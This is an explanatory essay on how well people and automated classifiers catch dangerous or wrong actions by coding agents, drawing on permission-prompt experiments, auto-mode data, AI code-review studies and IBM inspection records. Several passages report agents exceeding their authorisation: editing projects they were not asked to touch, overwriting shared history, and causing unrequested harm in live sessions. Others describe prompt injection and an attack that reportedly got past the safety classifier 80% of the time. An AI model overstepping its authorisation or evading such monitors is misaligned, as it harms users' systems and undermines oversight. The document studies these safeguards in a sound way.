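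Sometimes careful reading wouldn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the tool approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, an agent might ask to run this command:

`python3 setup.py`

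It looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show the script.

An approval rate can't show whether people catch dangerous commands unless we know which commands were dangerous. The most quoted figure in this debate is that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex, but most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

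### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

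The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each blocked a command that the other allowed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

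Adding the testers to the classifier would have made almost no difference, because they caught six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

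The test environment is a more serious limitation. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. People may overstate how careful they are, but a developer whose company's database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt than a paid tester does.

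The experiment also planted only dangerous commands, so it couldn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier test provides some of this missing evidence. In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic reports that the classifier was run on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

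In another experiment, people did much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of tasks such as email and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately refused about 60% of those seven. Yan's figures imply that a model reviewing the actions automatically blocked about 54%, so it had no clear advantage over them.

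Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts rather than dozens, had just practised judging examples, and needed to refuse more than a third of the actions. An unwanted purchase is also easier to recognise than a dangerous shell command. People seem able to judge requests when there are few of them, bad ones are common and the wording is plain. Permission prompts in a coding agent usually meet none of these conditions, so Anthropic's result is probably closer to what happens there, even if 13.6% is too low for developers working on their own systems.

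Neither experiment tested people's judgement of plans or diffs. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people approve too readily at every stage.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model rated each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the ten-point harm scale, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

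Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval included harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is evidence about real work, which the experiment can't provide, but users chose which mode to use. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who follow that advice do their riskiest work under manual approval, so serious harm could be more common there even if manual approval worked just as well as auto mode. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because people use it for long tasks that give an agent more chances to go wrong.

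The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, the serious share would fall without any improvement in safety. The experiment avoids both difficulties because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

### "The End of Code Review"

Some researchers would extend automated checks to the code itself. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that software teams should stop requiring a person to review every change. It is a position paper that draws on earlier studies and presents no new data.

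The first claim is that agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply and quickly than people can. These purposes include finding defects, enforcing a team's standards and spreading knowledge among colleagues. A person usually reads only the diff, while an agent can also read the complete files, the tests and the history of each function. It can then fix a problem and rerun the tests without waiting for anyone.

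The second claim is that having people review agents' code is a "dead end". Agents can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing subtle errors, and Monperrus expects tired reviewers to approve them because the code looks right and the tests pass. Faster agents also lengthen the review queue, which puts reviewers under more pressure to approve changes without checking them carefully.

Third, Monperrus believes that human review of routine changes already takes more time than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on code review, and changes can wait days for a reviewer. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for a person to find, but review still takes as much of that person's time.

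Four implications for software teams follow from this:

- An agent's sign-off replaces a colleague's approval for most changes, on the basis of tests, security scans and a written report.
- Developers spend less time reading lines of code and more time specifying what they want and judging the system as a whole.
- Teams need other ways to pass on knowledge, such as programming in pairs, because they lose the conversations that code review used to prompt.
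- Volunteers who maintain open-source projects can respond to contributions much faster.

People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Monperrus would also have people approve any change "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to".

This last exception could cover a lot of ordinary work. If the product manager never wrote down that the billing endpoint should return the plan for the next bill, a reviewing agent would find nothing wrong with code that returns today's plan. To know that the change should go to a person, someone would first have to notice the missing requirement, which is most of the reviewer's work.

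Critics also say an agent may not understand a system's long-term design well enough to protect it. Monperrus replies that line-by-line review was never good at this and that teams should protect the design through design documents and separate architecture reviews. People would then read fewer diffs but still review designs, which leaves them more to do than the paper's title suggests and is similar to what advocates of plan review recommend.

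The paper's main evidence of what agents can do is that they now resolve more than 80% of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects. SWE-bench counts a problem as solved when the project's tests pass, so these results aren't evidence against Dexter Horthy's complaint that agents write code that passes its tests but is hard to change later.

### How developers receive automated reviews

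Developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI tool that comments on pull requests, give some idea of how ready automated review is. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 CodeRabbit comments on 239 open-source projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%. The remaining 7.3% started a discussion among the team.

The researchers also classified the reasons for rejection, mostly with the help of an AI model:

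| Why developers rejected the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen a simpler or weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred a different style | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

In one case, CodeRabbit wrongly flagged some code as at risk of loading pages forever. The developer replied that this couldn't happen because the server determined whether there was another page. In another case, CodeRabbit suggested error handling that the developer had deliberately left out of a prototype. The suggestion was reasonable, but it was made without information about what the developer was trying to do.

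These figures cover only comments that received a reply, about 9% of those CodeRabbit made on the selected projects. Developers may have fixed some of the other problems without replying, and ignored many more comments. The data also end in September 2025, and the accepted share had been rising by about half a percentage point a month, so a newer reviewer would probably do better.

OpenAI's reviewer seems to have done better inside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The team tuned the reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even though this meant missing more real problems, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. This trade-off suits a tool that assists a human reviewer better than one that replaces the human, because nobody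 else will look for the problems a replacement misses.

An automated reviewer may also share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. OpenAI used the same underlying model to write and review code. Developers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for those written by people, and the reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues note that the two sets of code differ, so the shared model may not be the reason. Monperrus accepts the risk and suggests using several independent agents, with specialised models for security.

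### What the action classifier does not judge

Auto mode checks whether an agent's actions might be dangerous, which is much narrower than checking whether its code is right. The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. For most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to websites, a classifier first applies a fast filter, then reasons more carefully about any action the filter flags as possibly dangerous. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to approve something harmful.

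When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval. These rules are suited to preventing irreversible damage and leaks. For example, the classifier stopped an attempt inside Anthropic to publish an internal report on a public site.

None of the errors in the billing example would trigger the classifier, because the agent makes them all through ordinary edits to project files. Even if the classifier worked perfectly, the endpoint would still return the wrong price plan. Anthropic justifies skipping these edits by saying that people can review them later through version control. Auto mode therefore relies on someone or something else to review the diff.

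An agent can also do more than it was asked without breaking any rule. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others as well.

The classifier also sometimes misjudges what the user has authorised. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that someone who already checks every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode.

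### Simon Willison's objections

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that a classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands still allows 11%. An agent that works for hours may take thousands of actions, so even if dangerous ones are rare, one will eventually get through.

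Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic had commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test such attacks, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any classifier could recognise a software package that looked legitimate but stole data. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described a different kind of attack that, according to security researcher Johann Rehberger, got past auto mode 80% of the time.

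His deeper objection is that a model may judge the same action differently on different occasions. Cursor's developers had to test their classifier repeatedly for cases that it sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked, although Monperrus describes agents' reviews as "deterministic", meaning the same input always gives the same answer. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) says he would rather run agents in a sandbox, which puts fixed limits on the files and websites they can reach. A sandbox can limit the damage from an attack without recognising it, but it can't tell whether a permitted edit is correct, so it doesn't catch the errors in the billing endpoint.

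### Asking people less often

A sandbox and a classifier together can remove nearly all approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the automated reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. It refused seven, and the agent found another way to proceed after four of those refusals. That left three decisions for a person, compared with 720 under manual approval.

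There is little evidence that people will think harder about three questions than about 720, as supporters of automated checks hope. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so fatigue can't explain most of their failures.

Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but they let through about 60% of the actions nobody had requested, compared with about 40% among people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually approved when prompted. Even rare prompts may need to tell people what an action will change and whether they can undo it, as Salerno and colleagues recommend.

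## What inspections of designs and of code have found

Plan approval depends on people catching problems before code exists. IBM's inspection records are the closest older evidence of how much people can catch at that stage, but those inspections took several trained people many hours, while one person answers a permission prompt in seconds.

### How an inspection worked

Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described the procedure in 1976. A typical team had four members: the designer, the coder who would turn the design into a program, a tester, and a moderator who ran the inspection and usually came from another project. A design was ready for the team once each of its statements stood for roughly three to ten instructions of code. The team then worked through five steps:

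1. The designer explained the design to the others.
2. Each member studied the documents alone. They also looked at the kinds of error that recent inspections had found, and at a checklist of clues to each kind.
3. The team met to find errors. One member, usually the coder, described in their own words how they would implement the design, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. When someone spotted an error, the moderator wrote it down and the group moved on without hunting for a solution.
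4. The author corrected the errors.
5. The moderator checked every correction. If more than 5% of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again.

The code went through much the same steps as soon as it compiled cleanly, before anyone tested it. An error was anything that would make the program malfunction or keep it from doing what someone had specified or expected.

Inspection was slow. For systems software, Fagan allowed each person an hour of preparation for every 100 lines of code that a design would become, and an hour of meeting for every 130. At that pace, four people would spend a total of about 70 hours inspecting a design for 1,000 lines of code, not counting time to correct it.

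### What the 82% covers

People often quote Fagan's study for the claim that inspections find 82% of errors, a figure that comes from a single program at Aetna, an insurance company. In 1975, two programmers there wrote 4,439 lines of COBOL, a language for business software, and teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines. Early testing found another eight per thousand, and nobody found any more in acceptance testing or the first six months of use. The inspections therefore found 38 of the 46 known errors per thousand lines, or 82%.

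In a systems programming project at IBM, design and code inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Fagan pointed out that each inspection alone must have found less than that. Because the figure combines both inspections, it doesn't show how many errors the team caught before the code existed.

Both percentages also leave out errors that nobody ever noticed, which a true detection rate would include in the total. Six months of trouble-free use suggests that few serious errors remained in Aetna's program, but it is weaker evidence about errors that show up only in rare circumstances.

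Fagan also compared inspections with walk-throughs, which are looser reviews that the author usually leads and in which nobody works from a checklist. Three designers and 13 programmers used inspections while building part of an operating system. Between unit testing and system testing, their software had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than a comparable piece of software whose team had used walk-throughs. The two pieces of software may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that how people read a design affects what they find.

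Inspecting the design appeared to save more time than inspecting the code. Fagan estimated that the design inspection saved 94 hours of programmers' time per thousand lines of code, and the code inspection 51. This fits the leverage argument for reviewing plans. But most of the saving came from avoiding corrections that programmers would have had to make later, and a coding agent can now make many of those itself. Fagan also believed that late corrections took 10 to 100 times as much work as early ones, but Menzies and colleagues found nothing close to that.

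### Separate counts for design and code

A pilot project inside IBM provides the separate figures missing from the 82%. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a manual for companies considering the method, describes how a team of five built a system for tracking machine parts, which came to 6,271 lines of code. The team inspected outlines of some of the programs, called the "initial design", then the detailed designs, and finally the code.

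For each error, the moderator recorded whether something was missing, wrong or unnecessary. An error was "major" if it would cause a malfunction or prevent the program from doing what it was supposed to do, and "minor" otherwise.

| Inspection | Major: missing | Major: wrong | Major: unnecessary | All major errors | All errors | Hours of work per major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial design | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 21.8 |
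| Detailed design | 28 | 11 | 1 | 40 | 190 | 4.8 |
| Code | 40 | 50 | 4 | 94 | 241 | 3.2 |

The major errors in the detailed designs were mostly omissions. Slightly more than half of the major errors in the code were things the programmer had written incorrectly. IBM's manual offers an explanation. People reading a design can guess what the designer meant, so a designer can easily leave something out. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, can't fill in what is missing, so programmers have to spell everything out and have more chances to get it wrong.

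Even so, the code inspections found 40 major omissions, more than the team had found in the designs. Some were probably things the programmer had skipped that were in the design, but others may have been missing from the design too, and nobody noticed until they read the code. The counts don't show how many omissions were of each kind.

Later testing found another 52 errors, for a total of 188 if we leave out the minor errors from the inspections, as the manual does. The design inspections had caught 42 of the 188 (22%), and the code inspections caught 94 of the remaining 146 (64%). Together they found 72%, close to the two thirds that Fagan reported for systems programming.

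The 22% is the relevant figure for a person who approves a design and never looks at the code. It doesn't measure how well people read designs, because many of the 188 errors didn't exist until someone wrote the code. It is close to the 20% in the leverage arithmetic example, where a plan shows four of ten errors and a reader notices two.

The team spent 4.8 person-hours finding each major error in the detailed designs and 3.2 in the code, which doesn't support the claim that early reading is the most efficient. When minor errors are included, the detailed designs took slightly less time per error, at 1.0 person-hours compared with about 1.3 in the code. These figures give a design flaw that affects a whole program the same weight as a slip in one line, so early reading may have been more useful than they suggest. This was one small project by people who were new to inspections and had skipped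 some of the initial design inspections.

During the project, the team began reading a list of planned tests alongside each detailed design. If a test covered a situation that the design ignored, one of the two had to be wrong. IBM's manual describes this as a successful check on whether both were complete. The same check could work for the billing endpoint. The agent's plan doesn't mention storing customers' price plans, so a reviewer can't object to it. But the reviewer could ask for a test in which a customer switches price plans between two requests, which would fail if the agent stored the old one.

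### Omissions that readers miss

Some design errors are noticed only when people read the code. IBM's manual breaks down 348 errors from code inspections, as an example of what inspectors should study before a meeting. It classifies 77 of them, or 22%, as design errors. In 31 of these the design was missing something, in 32 it was wrong, and in 14 it included something unnecessary.

Fagan's paper includes a sample error list from the inspection of a program that processed people's names. At line 75, the inspectors noted that the design should have allowed for a full stop in a surname, as in "St. John". A design that only calls for checking the name looks reasonable, and few readers would think about punctuation. The problem is easier to notice in code that tests the name one character at a time.

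Many omissions escape readers of both the design and the code. *Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981) analysed problem reports from large software projects to find errors discovered only late in development or after the software was in use. Most were cases of omitted logic, in which the code was simpler than the problem required. Omissions, which design inspectors find more often than any other kind of error, are therefore also the kind most likely to survive until late in a project.

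These findings are compatible because a reader can't see an omission in the document itself. A careful reader may question an incorrect formula, but to notice a missing step they have to compare the document with something else, such as the requirements, a checklist or their own knowledge of the problem. Fagan's sample checklist for design logic reflects this, with 14 questions about what might be missing, four about what might be wrong and one about what might be unnecessary. One of the 14 is whether the program stores values after calculating them. Glass thought that peer reviews and extremely thorough testing might help most against omitted logic, but also called for new methods.

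### Developers who review their own designs

Records from the Personal Software Process can show what share of the errors in a design a reader catches, which IBM's counts can't do because they combine errors from different origins. The Personal Software Process is a training method in which developers write a series of programs, reviewing their own designs before coding and their own code before testing. They log every defect, along with the stages at which they introduced and removed it.

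*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) examined data from courses in the method. It found that developers caught 53% of the defects they had introduced during design when they reviewed the design. The other 47% went into the code, where someone might find them later with more work.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied how reading speed affects the share of defects that developers find. They analysed two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, and used statistical models to control for other factors. Developers who read at the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two thirds of the defects in their design reviews and more than half in their code reviews.

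These developers were therefore at least as good at finding defects in a design as in code. Together with the IBM pilot, this suggests that early review is limited mainly by how many of the eventual errors are already in the design. A careful reader may find half or more of those, but can't find errors that the programmer will introduce later while writing the code.

The rate would probably differ for someone reviewing another person's design, or an agent's. Authors know what they meant, so they can recognise a step they forgot to write down, but they also bring any misunderstanding of the task to the review. An outsider lacks that knowledge but doesn't start with the author's misunderstanding, and these data can't show which matters more. The developers also logged their own defects, so the records leave out any that nobody noticed.

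At the limit of 200 lines an hour, a developer would spend about ten hours on 2,000 lines of code. Dex wanted to replace that much code with a 200-line plan, though he later reversed his advice. The limit applies to the size of the program rather than the length of the plan, so it doesn't mean that a 200-line plan needs an hour. But a reader who wants to think through everything the plan will turn into may need much longer than its length suggests.

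### What present-day reviewers find

Code review between colleagues finds a different mix of defects than IBM's inspections did. *Does Order Matter?* cites research in which 75% of the defects found were evolvability defects. Reviewers in that research found 388 defects in one group of reviews and 371 in another. At Microsoft, only about 15% of reviewers' comments concerned a possible defect.

The 75% figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the defects in the code were evolvability defects. Suppose a change contains 50 evolvability defects and 50 functional ones, and that a reviewer notices the first kind more easily:

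| Kind of defect | Present | Share the reviewer notices | Found | Left in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolvability | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Functional | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |

Evolvability defects make up half of the defects present but three quarters of those found. Two thirds of the defects that remain are functional. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that reviewers find a larger share of evolvability defects than of functional ones. Anyone who reads the line that names a variable `x2` can see that the name is unhelpful. To see that a stored price plan will go out of date, a reviewer has to imagine a customer switching plans and then look for code that clears the stored copy.

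The timing of reviews also affects which kinds of defects they find. Fagan's teams inspected code before testing it, so mistakes that a simple test would have exposed were still in it. Developers today have often run automated tests before a colleague sees the change. If the tests work well, the reviewer is left with fewer functional defects, mostly ones that tests don't catch.

At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 54% of reviewed changes still contained bugs, so functional defects were evidently not rare there. But this figure doesn't measure the share of bugs that reviewers caught, because a change counts as containing bugs even if reviewers removed several and missed only one.

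The same caution applies to IBM's detailed designs. Omissions made up most of the major errors people found in them, but the designs may have contained many more that they missed. Glass's results suggest that at least some did.

### From design documents to agents' plans

An agent's plan usually contains less detail than the designs in these studies. IBM's manual sets a standard of 15–25 lines of code for each statement of an initial design and 3–10 for each statement of a detailed design. Dex's example of a 200-line plan for a 2,000-line change has ten lines of code per line of plan, the upper limit for a detailed design. But some lines of a plan describe the existing code, list files or explain how to run the tests, so each line that describes a step stands for more than ten lines of code. Many plans are therefore probably closer to an initial design, the stage at which IBM's pilot team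 found only two major errors. The 1,000-line plans that HumanLayer later gave up on were much more detailed.

The pilot team also required a detailed design to specify the values that one part of the program passed to another, the codes it returned and the wording of its messages. The plan for the billing endpoint calls for errors when a subscription is missing or cancelled, but gives no codes. Under the team's rules, the plan would have to include a code for each case, and a reader could object if it gave 200, which means success. The agent could still type the wrong number later, so someone would also have to check the diff.

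Without such rules, a reader has trouble telling an omission from a detail that the agent can safely settle alone. IBM's inspectors could also compare a detailed design with the initial design. Someone who approves an agent's plan can often compare it only with their own short request, which may leave out the same things as the plan.

Plan approval is also much less formal than an inspection. One person reads the plan, usually without training, a checklist or a moderator. IBM's comparisons suggest that formality matters. Besides Fagan's 38% difference, IBM's manual compares the pilot with a similar project whose team used walk-throughs. Later testing and installation found 1.8 errors per thousand lines in the pilot's software and 8.7 in the other project's. Both comparisons are between whole projects, but both favor inspections. Detection rates from inspections are therefore more likely to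 overstate than understate what one person finds in an agent's plan.

The two kinds of review also differ in who explains the work. In a design inspection, the coder often explained to the group how they would build someone else's design, so the group could notice a misunderstanding before the coder wrote any code. IBM's manual advises against letting the author explain the work, because the author's interpretation can hide an error. A coding agent usually writes the plan, explains it and carries it out. If it has misread the request, its explanation will probably contain the same mistake. A colleague who restates the plan might expose the mistake, but the inspection studies didn't test this with agents.

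Gaps in a design may also be more dangerous when an agent writes the code, because the agent may guess what belongs in them instead of asking. IBM's manual describes a person reading a design in much the same way. The finished code will then compile and may pass its tests, and nothing will mark where the agent guessed.

Part of the benefit of inspections came from what designers and programmers learned. In IBM's pilot, their individual error rates fell over the weeks, and people who had mostly served as inspectors also did well when their own work was inspected. IBM's manual attributes this to the feedback they received, although the programs also differed in difficulty. An AI agent can use corrections to fix its plan, but it may repeat the mistake in its next session unless someone adds the lesson to its standing instructions.

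## How size, reading order and fatigue affect reviewers

IBM's inspectors had hours to study each design or program. A developer who works with agents may have less time and far more to read. Horthy stopped reading agents' code because there was so much of it, but later advised people to read it after all. That advice helps only if people can read the code carefully.

The usual advice is to review at most 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. It comes from a study at Cisco that Smart Bear, which sold code review software, completed in 2006.

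### The Cisco study

For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's audio and video conferencing software before it was committed. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, Smart Bear's own summary published by AgileConnection, covers 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. Developers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review exceeded 200 lines, so Smart Bear called 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

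Developers who read quickly also found fewer defects per line. Conley, a programmer who wrote about the study, notes that the number of defects found per line was below average in 87% of the reviews faster than 450 lines an hour. Smart Bear recommended reading no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Its advice to stop after about an hour comes partly from combining this speed limit with its size limit, since reading 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour.

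Cisco's developers used Smart Bear's product for the reviews, and it also collected the data. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, described the project to Dr. Dobb's as a study of lightweight review "using our tool". Smart Bear had a commercial reason to find that such reviews work. Its summary of the study omits the statistical methods, which the company says are in its book.

The measure, defects found per thousand lines, is a bigger problem than the sponsor. It depends on how many defects the code contains as well as how many the reviewer notices. The Cisco reviews averaged 1,280 lines, so some probably included large blocks of code that developers had moved or copied. Such code may contain few new defects per line, in which case reviewers would find fewer without missing more. Reading speed is also hard to interpret, because reviewers have to stop and write up each defect they find, so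 faulty code takes longer to review.

### An experiment that counted missed defects

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli added defects to three real changes to a text editor, one small and two larger, so that they would know which defects reviewers missed. Fifty people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed the small change first and then the larger two in random order, with no time limit.

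The first five columns below come from the study, and the last two follow from its averages:

| Lines shown | Defects present | Found, on average | Share found | Minutes spent | Found per 1,000 lines | Lines read per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 3 | 1.8 | 59% | 8 | 57 | 220 |
| 233 | 10 | 3.5 | 35% | 27 | 15 | 520 |
| 490 | 9 | 3.2 | 35% | 24 | 6 | 1,230 |

The participants found the same share of the defects in both larger changes, but by Smart Bear's measure their reviews of the 233-line change would look more than twice as effective as those of the 490-line change. Much of the longer change was moved code, and the participants read that change more than twice as fast as the shorter one and did no worse. The number of lines alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a change is to review.

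Size still seems to matter. The 59% and 35% aren't strictly comparable because the changes contained different defects, so Baum and colleagues also compared one kind of mistake that appeared in both a small and a large change. In the small change, a function expected a column's old position followed by its new one, but the code passed them the other way round:

`columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());`

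Of the 50 participants, 38 (76%) noticed the swap. Of the 25 who reviewed the 490-line change before the other large one, only nine (36%) noticed a similar swap in it.

These results support keeping changes small, but not treating 200 to 400 lines as safe. Reviewers missed about two thirds of the defects in the 233-line change. They had never worked on the text editor and couldn't ask its authors questions, so a team reviewing its own code might do better. A developer who has handed an unfamiliar part of a project to an agent is more like these reviewers than like that team.

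### Splitting a large change

If small changes are easier to review, splitting large ones may help. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 28 developers and graduate students. The participants first added features to a simple arcade game to learn its code. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes that gave one enemy new behaviour and reorganised code shared by all the enemies. Half received all the changes in one pull request, and the rest received a separate pull request for each purpose.

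The researchers had planted three defects, so each group of 14 could have reported 42 in total:

| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. In one false alarm, a participant reviewing the combined pull request said that only one class used a certain method, when several others did too. Separating the changes may make the purpose of each part easier to see, even if it doesn't help people find more defects.

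The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from splitting, and the change it split was already small. But it raises a doubt about relying on small pull requests to make agents' work reviewable. Splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of reading, whereas the small change in Baum and colleagues' experiment was less work in total.

### Where a defect appears

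Code review tools usually list files alphabetically. Bacchelli (2022), a co-author of both of these experiments, reports in a set of slides that reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves were to the next file in the list.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether this affects what people find. They asked 106 participants to review five short Java files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. For some participants, the researchers swapped the two files. One defect was in a rule for customer discounts:

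`if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5)`

The defect was a line of code that left out level 2, although the documentation promised a discount to customers at levels 2 to 4. When the file with the defect came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. Fregnan and colleagues describe this as 64% lower odds. The odds fell further than the share of people who found the defect because odds compare the number who found it with the number who missed it.

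The other defect was a missing instruction that caused the program to charge the wrong shipping cost for the United Kingdom. 52% of participants found it when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Position may therefore matter much more for some defects than for others. Participants kept the first file on screen for about 8.6 minutes on average, and the last for 6.1. Yet most said that a defect's position had not affected whether they found it.

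Comments in real projects follow a similar pattern. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files later in the list received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of lines changed and whether the file was a test.

Whether this leads to more bugs is much less clear. *Does Order Matter?* followed 756,814 files from pull requests in 182 projects. It counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change that file included a fix for a bug in it. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. The effect is tiny, and files with a later fix had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the rest.

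The measure is also rough. The study identified fixes by searching developers' descriptions for words such as "bug", "error" and "fail", and a later fix may concern a bug that existed before the review. Alphabetical order isn't random, so files near the end of a list may differ from those at the start.

The same study's results don't fully support the advice to keep changes small. By this measure, more than 60% of files in pull requests of two or three files needed a later fix, compared with 35% in pull requests of ten files and 59% in those of more than 20. The researchers suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. It may also be that developers often fix a file through several small changes in a row, which would raise the figure for small pull requests even if reviewers had missed nothing.

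In the same study, each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any particular file received a comment. With ten additional files, the odds are about 60% lower. A file without comments may be correct, but in a large pull request it is also more likely that nobody looked at it closely.

Grouping related parts of a code change together might help reviewers, although the evidence is weak. Baum and colleagues also compared sensible orders with deliberately poor ones that scattered related code. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects per hour with the better orders and 7.0 with the worse ones, but results varied so much between people that the difference could be chance. The researchers had wanted at least 60 participants but got 50.

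### Defects that span several parts of the code

Some defects are hard to find in any reading order because no single line looks wrong. The stored price plan in the billing example is one of these. To catch it, a reviewer has to keep that line in mind while searching the rest of the program.

Baum and colleagues tested whether people with better working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, find more of these defects. After the reviews, 45 participants tried to remember sequences of letters while doing arithmetic. For defects that required combining several parts of the code, the correlation between their scores and the number they found was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For other defects, it was about zero.

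Memory was only part of the explanation. The time people spent was more strongly related than memory to how many defects they found. If an overloaded memory were the main problem, participants with weaker memories should have had a noticeably larger drop in performance on the larger changes, but they did not. Some reviewers may have put less effort into each line.

Records from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, show which security defects reviewers tend to miss. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews*, compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers approved one. The balance differed enormously between kinds of defect:

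| Security defect | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Letting simultaneous operations interfere with each other | 73 | 10 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Failing to control access | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

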